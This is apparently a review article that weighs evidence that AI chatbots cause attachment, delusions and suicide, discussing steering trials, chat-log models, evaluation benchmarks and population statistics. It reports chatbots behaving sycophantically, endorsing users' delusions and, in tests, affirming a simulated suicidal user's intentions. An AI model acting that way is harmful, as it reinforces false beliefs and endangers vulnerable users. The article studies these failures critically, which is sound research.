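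A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the behaviour of models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. In a preliminary test, 297 people rated conversations at different values of λ, and the relationship-seeking they perceived rose roughly linearly with λ.

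The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants who received a warmer chatbot therefore probably received a more sycophantic one too, and the trials cannot separate the two effects.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults enrolled to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues assigned each person one of five settings, from λ = −1 to λ = 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later. Few people dropped out, and the dropout rate did not differ between settings.

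### More attachment, but no detectable change in health

Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. This measure of separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) than with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). At the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). In the second trial, a single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, which suggests that people develop it only through repeated conversations.

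Separation distress and demand for companionship did not keep rising with the dose, but peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. People also rated the chatbot less engaging at λ = 1 than at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive warmth puts people off, much as robots that look almost human can. The trial tested no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models on the same behaviour and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28. That is closer to 0.5, the setting that produced the most attachment, than to 0 or 1.

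Emotional health, which combined scales of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, did not follow this curve. After four weeks, the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Hill objected to reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", but his objection matters less here because the first interval is so narrow. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and a quarter of people score above some cut-off. If everyone's score worsened by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the cut-off would rise from 25% to about 26.6%. The trial makes a larger average effect unlikely, at least over four weeks of short conversations. But this result compares one kind of chatbot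 with another, so both kinds could have helped or harmed people equally.

The topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy (95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01). On the assumptions above, a difference of that size would raise the share with depressive symptoms from 25% to about 27%. The emotional group also relied on the chatbot more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth.

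Kirk and colleagues think that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed. Compared with people who had only a single session, the policy group's emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better, while the emotional group's was about the same. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people were not randomised between the two trials. It is also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot for four weeks would improve emotional health. The randomised finding is only that emotional conversations led to slightly worse emotional health than policy conversations did.

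### A "number needed to harm" of 23

The figure from these trials that is easiest to misread is the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive an exposure for one extra person to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)*

Kirk and colleagues put the number needed to harm at 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). The number fell to 11 when they compared relationship-seeking chatbots discussing emotional topics with relationship-avoiding chatbots discussing policy.

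In this calculation, "harm" means that a participant rated the chatbot as less likeable and engaging as the month went on, but reported feeling increasingly sad when each week's conversations ended. The idea comes from research on addiction, in which people may keep wanting a drug they enjoy less and less. Participants could fit this pattern without losing control of their use or being ill or impaired. The main analysis used only the direction of the two trends, so a slight fall in one rating and a slight rise in the other were enough.

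Some of the extra cases may also have a less worrying explanation. In the first session, relationship-seeking chatbots scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings that start high have further to fall as the novelty wears off. Sadness rose in every condition, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Someone who was charmed by the chatbot at first, got used to it and was a little sorry to lose it would fit the pattern. The number 23 is therefore not an estimate of how many users develop an addiction or a mental illness.

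### What the curves add to the case

Kirk and colleagues assigned the dose at random, so earlier loneliness or illness cannot explain the curve for separation distress. The curve is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, although it does not rise steadily like the figures for smokers that Hill admired.

Hill thought an irregular gradient would require a more complicated causal explanation. Here the explanation is fairly simple, because λ measures what the researchers did to the model, and warmth that seems fake may not feel like warmth to the user. Kirk and colleagues had also registered the hypothesis that people's preferences would be non-linear in λ before they ran their preliminary test.

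A hump also makes it misleading to compare only two levels of warmth. Suppose average attachment is 30 points for a cold chatbot, 40 for a moderately warm one and 33 for a very warm one. A study of the two extremes would find a difference of 3 points and miss most of the effect. If a company made the moderately warm chatbot even warmer, attachment could fall, and a researcher who looked only at that change might conclude that warmth prevents attachment.

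In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, people who used AI several times a day had slightly fewer depressive symptoms than those who used it once a day, but chance or differences between the groups could easily explain such a small gap.

No trial that assigned the dose has produced a comparable curve for the more serious alleged harms. Neither the OpenAI and MIT trial nor the trials by Kirk and colleagues measured delusions or suicidal acts as outcomes. Attachment might be a step towards either in a few people, but a gradient in attachment cannot show this.

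### Why an average can hide a threshold

A flat curve in a trial, like the weak average association in surveys, can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a relationship-seeking chatbot worsens the emotional health of one vulnerable participant in 200 by 2 standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. The average change is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported. About 800 people in their main trial received a relationship-seeking setting, so at this rate four of them could have deteriorated badly without any visible effect on the average.

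To monitor participants' welfare, Kirk and colleagues put a button for reporting harm in every conversation. Participants used it only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed at the end that they had enjoyed the study. These results are somewhat reassuring about distress that participants recognised, but less so about delusions, because a person who is becoming deluded may think the conversations are going unusually well.

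Some people may also come to harm only above a certain dose. If a vulnerable person becomes ill after several nights of five-hour conversations, a trial with sessions of five to ten minutes will not reach that threshold. Kirk and colleagues could not ethically have tested such a dose, and their null result does not apply to it.

Thresholds can also produce a smooth gradient. In another invented example, 1% of people come to harm if they use a chatbot for at least one hour a day, another 1% if they use it for at least two, and another 1% if they use it for at least three. The share of people harmed would rise in a straight line, from 1% at one hour to 2% at two and 3% at three, even though 97% of people are safe at all three doses and each of the others is harmed only on reaching their own threshold. Cutting everyone's use from three hours to two would protect only one person in a hundred.

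The size of these trials is also a problem for studying first episodes of psychosis. At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, one would expect about 0.04 cases among 2,028 people in four weeks. Even if chatbots multiplied the risk by ten, the expected number would be only 0.4, and the most likely result would be no cases.

To look for a threshold effect, researchers would have to count the people who became much worse at each dose instead of comparing averages. Suppose that 1% of people would deteriorate severely during the study anyway, and that a warm chatbot raises this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If researchers recruited from a clinic where a warm chatbot would cause severe deterioration in one patient in ten, fewer than 100 people in each group would be enough. Giving such patients a warmer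 chatbot would be hard to justify, but many of them already use chatbots, and researchers could randomly assign half of those users to a less warm setting.

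## Plausible mechanisms of harm

A less warm chatbot would protect vulnerable users only if something about a chatbot's replies contributes to their illness. Hill counted a plausible mechanism as support for a causal claim, but he did not require one, because current knowledge may be too limited to supply it. The more common problem with chatbots is that a mechanism is easy to imagine, and a persuasive account of how an agreeable chatbot might reinforce a delusion can make weak evidence look strong.

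### How agreement could strengthen a delusion

The usual explanation of harm starts with how companies train chatbots. Once a model has learned to continue text, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's replies and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that this passes human biases on to the model. People favour information that supports what they already believe, so they tend to score agreement highly. Suppose raters prefer the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 60% of the time. Training that rewards the reply they are more likely to prefer could produce a model that agrees almost every time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic.

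The model also adapts to the user during a conversation. It bases each reply on its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and several products carry over personal details from earlier chats. The longer a conversation runs in one direction, the more it shapes the next reply. If it is full of talk about a simulated universe, a reply that fits will probably be about one too.

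A user may mistake a chatbot's agreement for confirmation. Someone's agreement is evidence for a belief only to the extent that they would have disagreed if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot agrees with 95% of users' true beliefs and 90% of their false ones, but a user assumes that it agrees with only 20% of false ones. The user is 10% sure that the neighbours are spying, and the chatbot agrees three times. Each time, the user multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75, when the correct factor is at most 95 ÷ 90, or 1.06. The user ends up 92% sure instead of about 12%. Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

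Friends and relatives would normally disagree with the user at times. But a user who feels understood by a chatbot may see less of them or trust them less, and the chatbot keeps replying long after a friend would have changed the subject. The user then hears less disagreement and has fewer reasons to doubt the belief.

### Two accounts of the feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues call this process bidirectional belief amplification. The user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next message. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

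To show that such a loop is possible, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user, but weak evidence about whether people adapt to a paranoid chatbot, because a language model also played the user.

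Augustin and colleagues propose a similar loop, the "amplification spiral", a name they take from people with lived experience of it. They attribute it to chatbots combining linguistic alignment (copying the user's words and style), hyperpersonalised generation (producing content that fits the user's history and ideas) and sycophancy. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the model adapted to the user's style almost at once, while users' language moved gradually towards the model's. This is some evidence of influence in both directions, but on language, such as pronoun use, rather than on delusional beliefs. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as an untested hypothesis.

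Removing flattery may not be enough, because a chatbot can treat a delusion as fact without flattering the user. Nicholls and colleagues found that raters scored GPT-4o's praise as mild (1.00 on a scale from 0 to 3) but gave it 2.13 for accepting delusional claims as true.

### A statistical model of the loop

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop in real conversations. It used chat logs from 19 people, largely the same logs that Moore and colleagues had described. A language model labelled each of the 390,447 messages as delusional if the message seemed to express belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction and jokes did not count. The model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as delusional.

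Their model predicts whether the next message will be delusional from the delusional messages before it:

*log-odds for the user's message = α(H) + β(CH) × z(CH) + β(HH) × z(HH)*

*log-odds for the chatbot's message = α(C) + β(HC) × z(HC) + β(CC) × z(CC)*

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. H stands for the human and C for the chatbot, so CH is the chatbot's influence on the human and CC is the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Each α sets the odds when nobody has yet written anything delusional. Each *z* is the influence that has built up so far, and each β is the strength of its effect. The influence grows with every delusional message and then fades:

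*z now = e^(−λ) × (z before + new delusional messages)*

The effect halves every 0.69 ÷ λ turns, so a larger λ means faster fading. The table below uses the average estimates to show how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds that a later one is delusional.

| Path | Effect on the odds for the next message | Effect on the odds for the fifth message | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
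| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | × 1.02 | 0.81 |
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | × 2.6 | × 1.4 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | × 2.1 | × 1.3 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user had the largest immediate effect, but it faded within a few turns. The chatbot's earlier messages had a longer-lasting effect that could accumulate. Based on average estimates, a chatbot that has written nothing delusional has about a 7% chance of writing something delusional in its next message. If all its recent messages were delusional, the chance rises to about 81%, even if the user has written nothing delusional. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggest testing both whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after one.

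The path from chatbot to user matters most for the causal claim. When Mehta and colleagues removed it from their model, the fit became significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it can occur without any causal effect. Including the path also improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only about 1%, and with so many messages even a small improvement is statistically significant.

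The labels could also have produced some of this association. The language model was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have led it to label the user's next message delusional when that message was ambiguous. Most human raters disagreed with the model on about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional. Even perfect labels would describe only what people typed, and someone may type the same claim every night with growing certainty or growing doubt.

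### Tests with delusional and suicidal messages

Researchers have better evidence about how the chatbot behaves in this loop, because they can send it any message they like. In August 2025, Shen, Hamati and colleagues sent each of three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might write and 79 similar messages without psychotic content (*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, 2026). Clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them. In one message, the writer claimed that a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity. Gratzer quotes the reply in *From the Editor*. It called this an "incredible—and profound—calling" and then listed priorities for the mission.

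With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 25.84 times as high for replies to psychotic messages as for replies to other messages (95% confidence interval 12.45 to 53.66). With GPT-5 Auto, the paid default at the time, they were 8.53 times as high (3.05 to 23.84). Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 and nine, which come from a secondary analysis that treated each version separately and found odds ratios of 43.37 for the free version, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5 Auto. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of risks. If clinicians had objected to 5% of replies to other messages, an odds ratio of 25.84 would mean they objected to about 58% of replies to psychotic ones, or roughly 12 times the share.

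Shen and colleagues sent each message in a new conversation, but the reported delusions developed over long ones. Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of a long history. A researcher played a depressed, withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a simulation, which produced a 116-turn conversation. They gave five models none, part or all of it, followed by up to 16 worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

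| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. When the man hinted at suicide by describing his body as a chrysalis, GPT-4o presented his death as a new beginning. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies when they had more of the conversation, and some of those replies acknowledged earlier mistakes before questioning the delusion. However, Nicholls and colleagues used only one conversation and collected one reply for almost every combination of model, history and message. They collected five more replies from Grok to the suicidal message, of which four affirmed the man's intentions and one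 hedged.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. Most of these logs had also supplied data for Mehta and colleagues' model. A new model wrote its own reply to each user message, and a language model checked that reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

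Most of that difference does not reflect progress between models. Moore and colleagues had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any fresh set of replies would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, although it had produced most of the original replies. The original chatbots may also have had memories or instructions from their makers that the test left out. Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a lower rate (32.3%), and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic affinity, than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

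Moore and colleagues counted replies to suicidal users that encouraged harm separately from those that failed to discourage it. GPT-5.4 encouraged or assisted harm to the user or others in less than 1% of replies, but actively discouraged it in only 63.2%. With 350 earlier messages added to the chat history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

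GPT-5.4 also endorsed more delusions when given more of the conversation, whereas Nicholls and colleagues had found that its predecessor, GPT-5.2, became safer. The difference may be due to the type of conversation. Their role-played man's decline was steep and obvious, so a longer history gave a cautious model more warning signs. Real conversations move between topics, and hundreds of earlier messages may contain more friendly agreement than signs of illness. The real conversations are probably a better guide to how chatbots behave in ordinary use, even though an automated judge scored the replies.

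The largest of these tests covers other vulnerabilities as well as psychosis. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play 30 kinds of user, each combining a vulnerability such as mania, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder with an aim such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second language model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

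The replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and they grew more concerning as conversations went on. Scores were lower when the simulated user had the same aims but was psychologically healthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because a Claude model had also played the users and judged the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test.

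When 27 clinicians rated a sample of the replies, their scores correlated only modestly with the automated judge's (0.49), but two clinicians rating the same reply agreed even less (0.41). The scores do not show how often chatbots reply unsafely in real conversations, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested part of the loop experimentally. They replaced the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation. Because the researchers changed the reply themselves, this experiment provides stronger evidence than Mehta and colleagues' model does that a chatbot's bad replies lead to more of them. The effect was fairly small, and some of it may have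 occurred because the safer reply changed what the simulated user wrote next.

None of these tests includes a model released since the summer of 2026, and several of the tested models are already out of date. Repeating an old test on a new model may not solve this problem because, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a fixed set of test messages becomes less informative once developers have trained models on it.

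### The missing measurement

Each of these tests shows how often a particular model gave hazardous replies to particular text. Such replies are a fault in the product, and a company does not need to wait for proof of injury before fixing it. The tests do not show that anyone was harmed, because the patient was a script, a simulation or an excerpt from a conversation that had already ended.

The evidence lacks measurements of whether chatbots change how firmly people hold delusional beliefs. Mehta and colleagues point out that many people hold delusional ideas without being ill. Clinical delusions differ in how certain the person is, how much they think about the idea and how much it distresses them. A better chatbot reply might not have reduced the person's certainty, because directly contradicting a delusion often fails.

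Some studies come closer by measuring the user's side of the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) scores each of the user's messages for delusional language, but in its simulated dialogues GPT-5 writes those messages in the style of real Reddit users. Experiments with real people have measured outcomes other than delusional language. Dohnány and colleagues cite one in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected people's mood, and another in which people changed their answers to general-knowledge questions after a chatbot's advice. In the second, people who thought the chatbot was intelligent changed their answers more, while believing it was conscious mattered less. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which sycophantic replies made people more dependent on the chatbot. These experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a delusion, but a delusion is much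 harder to give up than a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question.

Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions in an experiment, but researchers could try to weaken existing ones. They could recruit people who already discuss an unusual belief with a chatbot and randomly assign half to a version that gently raises other explanations. Before and after each conversation, participants would rate their certainty from 0 to 100 and say what would change their mind. If certainty fell more with the questioning version, the chatbot's replies would have affected conviction. Researchers could not learn this from the transcripts alone, because a user who has become more certain may stop arguing.

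### Sleep loss, isolation, stimulants and mania

Alternatively, worsening mania could explain the escalation in a chat log even if the chatbot's replies do no harm. A person at the start of a manic episode may want to talk at three in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. They send it long messages about a great discovery, and it answers in the same style. As the mania worsens, their ideas become grander and the conversations longer.

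Other factors could also contribute to both heavy chatbot use and psychosis. Stimulants can keep a person awake and using a chatbot, and can also bring on psychosis. Isolation leaves people with more time for a chatbot and fewer friends to question a strange idea.

This explanation fits the long hours and the conversations at night. It also fits the grandiose beliefs that were so common in the Human Line Project's accounts, because grandiosity is typical of mania. According to Nicholls and colleagues, reported cases often have grandiose or manic features but usually lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of schizophrenia. A flattering chatbot could produce that pattern, but so could mania alone.

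It could also produce the statistical result that Mehta and colleagues found. Suppose a user sends 500 messages on sleepless nights, 40% of them delusional, and 500 on other nights, none of them delusional. The chatbot picks up the feverish tone of the sleepless nights and endorses a delusion in 60% of its replies then, but in only 10% on other nights. Its replies have no effect on the user. Now consider only the user's 800 messages that were *not* delusional:

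| Chatbot's reply | On sleepless nights | On other nights | User's next message is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 180 | 50 | 72 of 230 (31%) |
| Does not endorse one | 120 | 450 | 48 of 570 (8%) |

A delusional message is almost four times as likely after an endorsement from the chatbot, possibly only because endorsements are more common on sleepless nights. Mehta and colleagues' model adjusts for lasting differences between people and for the user's own recent messages. But the influence of those messages halves every 2.4 turns, so the model may miss a state that lasts all night.

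The rival explanation does not account for why a person who has slept badly before without becoming deluded would become deluded this time. It also does not rule out harm from the chatbot's advice. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, GPT-4o told the simulated man to consult his prescriber before stopping his medication, but also offered to help him record what he noticed without it. Grok gave another simulated user a plan for cutting off his family. A real patient who followed such advice could relapse or become isolated even if the chatbot had not made him more certain of his delusion.

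A chatbot might also cause some of the lost sleep. An earlier version of *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who shares exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot responds enthusiastically, so the user does more and sleeps less, which worsens the mania. In that loop, lost sleep is a mediator, and a company might prevent more harm by encouraging users to stop at midnight than by making the replies less agreeable.

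The two explanations predict different outcomes among people who sleep equally little and chat for equally long. If a chatbot's agreement strengthens delusions, people whose chatbot questions their delusions should end up less convinced of them than people whose chatbot agrees with them. If lost sleep or mania is the whole cause, the chatbot's replies should not affect how convinced people are.

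## Coherence with population trends and analogy with known harms

A causal claim is plausible if present knowledge allows for its mechanism, and coherent if it also fits what is known about the illness, such as who develops it and whether it is becoming more common. Hill, for example, thought it mattered that smoking could explain both the rise in lung cancer deaths and the difference in those deaths between men and women. Shimonovich and colleagues saw little use for coherence, partly because it is hard to separate from plausibility. But coherence is useful here because researchers can assess it with data collected for other reasons, such as health agencies' counts of suicides.

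The claim that chatbots can trigger or worsen psychosis fits the usual course of the illness. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the psychiatrist Taylor says that psychosis often starts after a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, in someone who was already vulnerable. A harder test is whether the number of cases has changed as chatbots have spread.

### What clinics have seen

Torous's impression is that little has changed. He told Harvard that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics is very different from the press reports, and that psychiatrists generally agree that people are not arriving at hospital and saying "AI caused this". But Psychiatric News reported that clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed a rise in patients with delusions involving AI.

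Both observations can be right, because Vanderbilt's 28 cases of "AI psychosis" amount to less than one a month in a very large medical centre. One psychiatrist there could easily have seen none of these patients, while another saw three and mentioned it to colleagues. Patients are also poor judges of the cause, since someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the truth will not blame it for an illness.

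The lack of a surge in first episodes is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a small one. If chatbots had doubled the number of first episodes, a clinic that normally sees 100 a year would see 200. A 4% increase would bring the count to only 104, which would be hard to detect because chance alone often moves such a count by 10 in either direction.

### Psychosis was rising before chatbots

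Larger populations reduce the problem of chance, but they have their own trends. In February 2026, Daniel Myran and colleagues published a study of about 12 million Ontarians born from 1960 to 2009, almost 153,000 of whom had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Among people aged 14 to 20, new diagnoses rose 60%, from 62.5 per 100,000 in 1997 to 99.7 in 2023, as McDonald reports in *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations*. Among people aged 21 to 50, the rate held steady or fell.

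ChatGPT was released only a little over a year before the end of that period, so chatbots cannot explain the rise. Myran considers substance use, including cannabis, a leading possible cause. Other possible causes given in the study are older parents, economic stress and some childhood experiences. *Age-period-cohort analysis of schizophrenia incidence in China and Japan*, whose data end in 2021, also found increasing risk outside Canada, among people born since the 1990s in China and since 2000 in Japan.

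Changes in diagnosis may account for part of the Ontario increase. Pharmacy Times' *Psychiatric Disorders Have Increased in More Recent Birth Cohorts, Study Suggests* (2026) compares people born in 2000–2004 with those born in 1975–1979. In the younger group, the rate of schizophrenia and closely related disorders was 1.32 times as high, but the rate of "psychosis not otherwise specified" was 2.89 times as high. Doctors use the second label when symptoms do not yet fit a particular disorder, so they may now be diagnosing people earlier or more readily. This probably does not explain the whole increase, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers counted only hospital diagnoses.

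The Ontario figures imply that the rate among young people grew by about 1.8% a year on average. If that continued, the rate would be over 5% higher in 2026 than in 2023, even if chatbots had no effect. A graph that began with ChatGPT's release would make this increase look like a result of chatbots.

### How large an effect would have to be

Suppose a share *p* of the population uses chatbots intensively, and this multiplies their risk of psychosis by RR. The total number of cases then becomes 1 + p(RR − 1) times what it would have been. The share of all cases that chatbots cause, known as the population attributable fraction, is:

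*attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))*

If 2% of people use chatbots intensively and their risk triples, intensive use would account for 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or about 4%, of cases. The table shows other combinations. The 22% is the research organisation RAND's figure, cited by Michigan Medicine, for the share of Americans aged 18 to 21 who use generative AI for mental health advice.

| Share exposed | Relative risk | Increase in total cases | Share of cases due to chatbots |
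|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 10 | 18% | 15.3% |
| 22% | 1.2 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 22% | 3 | 44% | 30.6% |

A tripled risk among a fifth of young adults would be easy to detect. If the risk tripled among only 2% of people, the harm to them would be serious, but total new cases would rise by only about 4%, which would be hard to detect. To distinguish that increase from chance by the usual statistical standard, researchers comparing two years would need about 4,800 new cases in each year. At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, that would require a population of about 18 million. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, since the existing trend in Ontario would produce a 4% increase in little more than two years.

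### Suicide and suicide attempts

Suicide statistics are more recent, and the national rate has been fairly stable. The age-adjusted US rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2018 and 14.1 in 2023 (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*). It fell to 13.7 in 2024, and the rate among people aged 15 to 34 also fell (Becker's Behavioral Health, *US suicide rate declines 2%*).

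Whether US suicides rose in 2025 depends on when the death records were counted. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, used records received by May 2026 and found 48,789 suicides, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, after late records had been added, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the number nearly 250 higher than in 2024. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 300 between two years with this many deaths. Only suicides with firearms increased, and there is no obvious reason why chatbots would affect only those.

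If chatbots had raised the number of suicides by 4% in a single year, about 1,950 more people would have died. An increase of that size would stand out in these figures unless other causes of suicide had declined at the same time, but a few hundred extra deaths would be too few to notice.

Suicide attempts vary more from year to year. In *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues analysed 527 million visits to American emergency departments between 2021 and 2025.

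| Year | Suspected attempts per month, ages 12–17 | Per 10,000 emergency visits, ages 12–17 | Per 10,000 emergency visits, ages 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,800 | 99.6 | 33.6 |
| 2022 | 3,540 | 82.9 | 33.9 |
| 2023 | 3,391 | 78.2 | 33.5 |
| 2024 | 3,225 | 73.3 | 32.7 |
| 2025 | 3,295 | 78.9 | 33.7 |

The rate for 12- to 17-year-olds rose by 7.6% in 2025, but this is weak evidence of an effect of chatbots. The number of suspected attempts rose by only 2%, and most of the increase in the rate came from a 5% fall in this age group's emergency visits for all reasons. The rate rose most sharply, by about 22%, among children aged 11 and under, who presumably use chatbots less than teenagers do. Among adults aged 55 to 64, the rate was 15% higher in 2025 than in 2021, but most of that increase had occurred by 2022.

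Surveys suggest that teenagers' mental health has improved since 2021. NHPR's *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows* (2025) describes a fall in suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing* (Wise, 2026) reports later drops in sadness and suicide risk, though critics objected that the government had left out important data.

Teenage suicide attempts could have fallen even if chatbots harmed some teenagers. Singichetti and colleagues suggest that teenagers' recovery from the isolation of the pandemic may have contributed to the decline. Suppose the rate would have fallen by 25% between 2021 and 2025 without chatbots, and chatbots then raised it by 5%. The rate would still have fallen by about 21%, almost exactly the observed decline. National totals also combine harm to some users with benefit to others, so the benefit can hide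 the harm. The trends count against any claim that chatbots have caused a large rise in teenage suicide attempts, but they are compatible with chatbots having caused hundreds of individual tragedies.

### Shared delusions

Population data cannot establish whether chatbots harm mental health, so people often argue by analogy with harms that are better understood. Hill, using thalidomide as an example, allowed this when the new evidence is "slighter but similar". An analogy is therefore more useful when the two cases are more alike.

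Psychiatrists most naturally compare chatbot-related delusions to *folie à deux*, or shared delusion. In JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a summary of comments on clinical risks lists shared delusion among the core mechanisms. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described the condition in 1877. Typically, one person has a psychotic illness, and a second, often a relative living with them in isolation, comes to share the delusion. The traditional treatment is to separate them, after which the second person's delusion sometimes fades, although many patients also need medication. Most of the evidence comes from case reports, so it is a poor guide to how often separation works.

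The analogy with delusions shared by two people supports the idea that a close companion's agreement can sustain a delusion. But separation is supposed to help the person who acquired the belief from the other, while the person who was ill first usually stays ill. A user who brings a delusion to a chatbot, which then adopts it, corresponds to the person who was ill first, so taking away the chatbot may not cure them. The analogy fits better if the chatbot introduced the idea.

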